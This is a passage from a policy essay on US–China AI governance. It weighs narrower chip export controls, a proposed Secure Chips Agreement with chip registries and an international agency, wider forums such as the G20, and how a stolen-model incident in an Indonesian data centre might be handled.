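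Narrower controls would remove much of the incentive to stay silent in the Indonesian case. The operator could legally serve a commercial Chinese customer, so it would have no reason to hide that customer from the police, and the customer could report whatever it had noticed. Both would still keep quiet if the chips were smuggled or the customer worked for the Chinese army.

The plan could fail because a company's civilian business may hide military work. If one of the Chinese companies that Washington has allowed to buy up to 75,000 H200s each secretly served the army, its full allotment would fill nearly a hundred data centres at the November rule's threshold. Limiting each licence to 5,000 chips, renewable after an audit, would reduce the number of chips at risk from each mistake to a fifteenth. But the army could still use a model that an honest company had trained for its own customers,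 without needing any chips itself. Congress is also moving in the opposite direction by proposing to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield proposes a much larger bargain, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries with adequate safeguards. An International AI Agency would write the standards and check whether countries met them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites. It would also help members share the benefits of AI.

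A country that wanted chips would first have to regulate its own AI developers. Developers would have to tell their government before starting a very large training run, protect model weights from theft and share safety test results. Data centres would have to report how customers used their chips. Later, regulators might gain the power to refuse permission for a training run or a release.

Belfield would build the agreement in four stages:

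1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Companies document every change of ownership, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chipmakers add security features, such as location checks or limits on how fast chips can exchange data.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agency.

Limits on data exchange between chips would allow a compromise. Members could sell a country chips that work well for answering users' questions but are hard to combine for a large training run. However, American experience with this idea is discouraging, because BIS dropped a similar test in 2023 after Nvidia designed chips around it.

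Chips soon go out of date, so a country couldn't stockpile enough for the next decade and then ignore the rules. Belfield also points out that the agreement would affect few other products, since these chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips.

He expects the agency to begin without China because the two countries are hostile to each other, China is angry about the chip controls, and the United States fears spying. But the agreement would give China a way to get restrictions lifted, which most of the present controls do not. Members could start selling China chips if inspectors confirmed that it met the standards. In the 1990s, China also made its promises about missiles and reactors when Washington had something to offer in return.

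The Secure Chips Agreement would put China in a much worse position than the nuclear treaty, which it joined as one of five recognised nuclear powers. The United States and its allies would write the agreement's rules, and China would apply to join. Belfield accepts that critics could call this an unfair hierarchy, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it too. He also expects the agreement to encourage smuggling, as current controls do.

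The United States faces a harder problem. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Belfield quotes, commits the agency to ensuring, as far as it can, that its help does not "further any military purpose". His adaptation for AI replaces military use with AI that is "unsafe or insecure". China could therefore meet every standard, guard its model weights perfectly and still use its new chips to train models for its army. The bargain would support non-proliferation, but the United States would give up much of what it wants from its export controls on China.

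If Indonesia and China both belonged to the agency, the stolen model would be easier to deal with than under any of the other plans. The Chinese company's chips would be legal and in the registry, and the operator would risk its supply of chips by hiding the theft. But a theft is evidence of poor safeguards, so a government that reported one might put its country's chips at risk. The agency could reduce this problem by punishing concealment rather than the theft itself. If China were still outside the agency, it might not get a warning.

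An agreement like this would also take years. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but its model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. He argued that the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

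### A wider forum

Washington and Beijing can't seize a server in Indonesia without Indonesia's help, which is one reason to include more countries. China already has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the United Nations, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

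According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the needs of the Global South, the poorer countries that have had little say over AI. He also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Countries that join gain skills and a voice, and China gains supporters. The organisation's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which is too general to guide a response to a stolen model.

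Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

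The G20 includes the United States, China and Indonesia, so every government in the imaginary case would take part in the talks. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker, though Beijing may doubt that such a close American ally is neutral. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both the United States and China.

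Washington may be the harder of the two to persuade. A White House official said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). A compact might avoid this objection by relying on existing bodies. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student prize essay, suggests using an international standards committee on which engineers from both countries already sit. The committee could agree on how to measure a model's dangerous abilities, which would help officials describe a stolen model in terms everyone understood.

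A compact could give Indonesia contacts in Washington and Beijing and require a response. The Indonesian police could also give both governments the gang's records while withholding those of the data centre's other customers. But this could be risky for Indonesia, because the November rule singles it out as a diversion risk and threatens governments that tolerate evasion.

### Can Washington keep the subjects apart?

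American officials can discuss chips and stolen models in separate meetings, but China decides whether a dispute over chips will affect the talks on stolen models. It has linked separate issues before. It suspended arms control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan, and it resumed work against drug trafficking when Washington lifted an export restriction. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that suspending cooperation is a way to get export controls eased.

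A column in Jewish World Review argues that the challenge is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. Washington makes that harder by giving the Treasury a leading role in both the AI dialogue and the chip rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' approval is not enough, and that without agencies that can test models and balance economic against security interests, the result is "a channel rather than a process". In the Indonesian case, an American official would have to decide within hours whether BIS could see a Chinese tip about the data centre.

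The best reply is that China has its own reasons to prevent attacks. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that Chinese leaders fear the United States could use advanced models against their networks, and that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the column in Jewish World Review. China would probably continue this work even without talks with the United States.

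But Beijing may want to prevent attacks at home without wanting to help Americans prevent them. In the Indonesian case, Beijing has an obvious reason to share the servers' address, because it wants the attacks on its bank to stop. If the gang were attacking only American hospitals, from servers in China, Beijing would gain much less by telling the United States. Its main reason to do so would be to keep receiving American warnings.

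Suppose, with invented numbers, that China gains 6 from a year of American warnings and loses 2 by sending its own. Suspending the exchange for a year would then leave China 4 worse off. If a suspension might win a concession on chips worth 40, China gains on average by suspending whenever the chance of success is above 10%. If the American warnings were worth 12, China would lose 10 by suspending, and the chance would have to be above 25%.

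Washington can help keep the two tracks separate by sending China warnings it values and by refusing to loosen export controls in exchange for restarting talks. That refusal would be hard to sustain, because after a serious attack an American president might well prefer to restart talks quickly, even if it meant approving a few export licences.

### Which plans fit together?

| Combination | Would it work? |
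|---|---|
| Technical talks and safety in parallel | Yes. Both avoid bargaining, and each country can act without waiting for the other. |
| Either of these and RAND's limits | Partly. The governments could share definitions and test results, but not the tests themselves. |
| Any of these talks and narrower controls | Yes, if Washington narrows the controls for its own reasons and not as payment. |
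| Narrower controls and a bargain over chips | Partly. Washington can't trade access that it has already given away. |
| A bargain over chips and a refusal to discuss controls | No, at least not at the same time. |
| A wider forum and any of the others | Usually, although the Secure Chips Agreement and China's organisation could become rival clubs. |

The United States could try to hold technical talks now and bargain over chip controls later. Beijing might then save its best safeguards for the bargain. To prevent this, Washington could promise to count any safeguards China adopted early towards a later deal. But it could not make that promise while refusing to discuss the controls.

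The order in which countries join also matters. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States and China have to lay the groundwork for any global conversation. He is probably right about rules for the most advanced models, since those two countries make nearly all of them. But rules on stolen models and rented servers need to involve the countries with the data centres from the start.

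Whichever plan they chose, the governments would need a rule about how BIS may use incident reports. American aviation has a useful model, in which pilots can report safety mistakes to NASA and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. A similar rule for AI could bar BIS from using a report against the company that sent it, while leaving BIS free to act on evidence it found elsewhere. The Indonesian operator would then have less to fear from reporting an incident, and a smuggler could not escape punishment by confessing to a safety problem.
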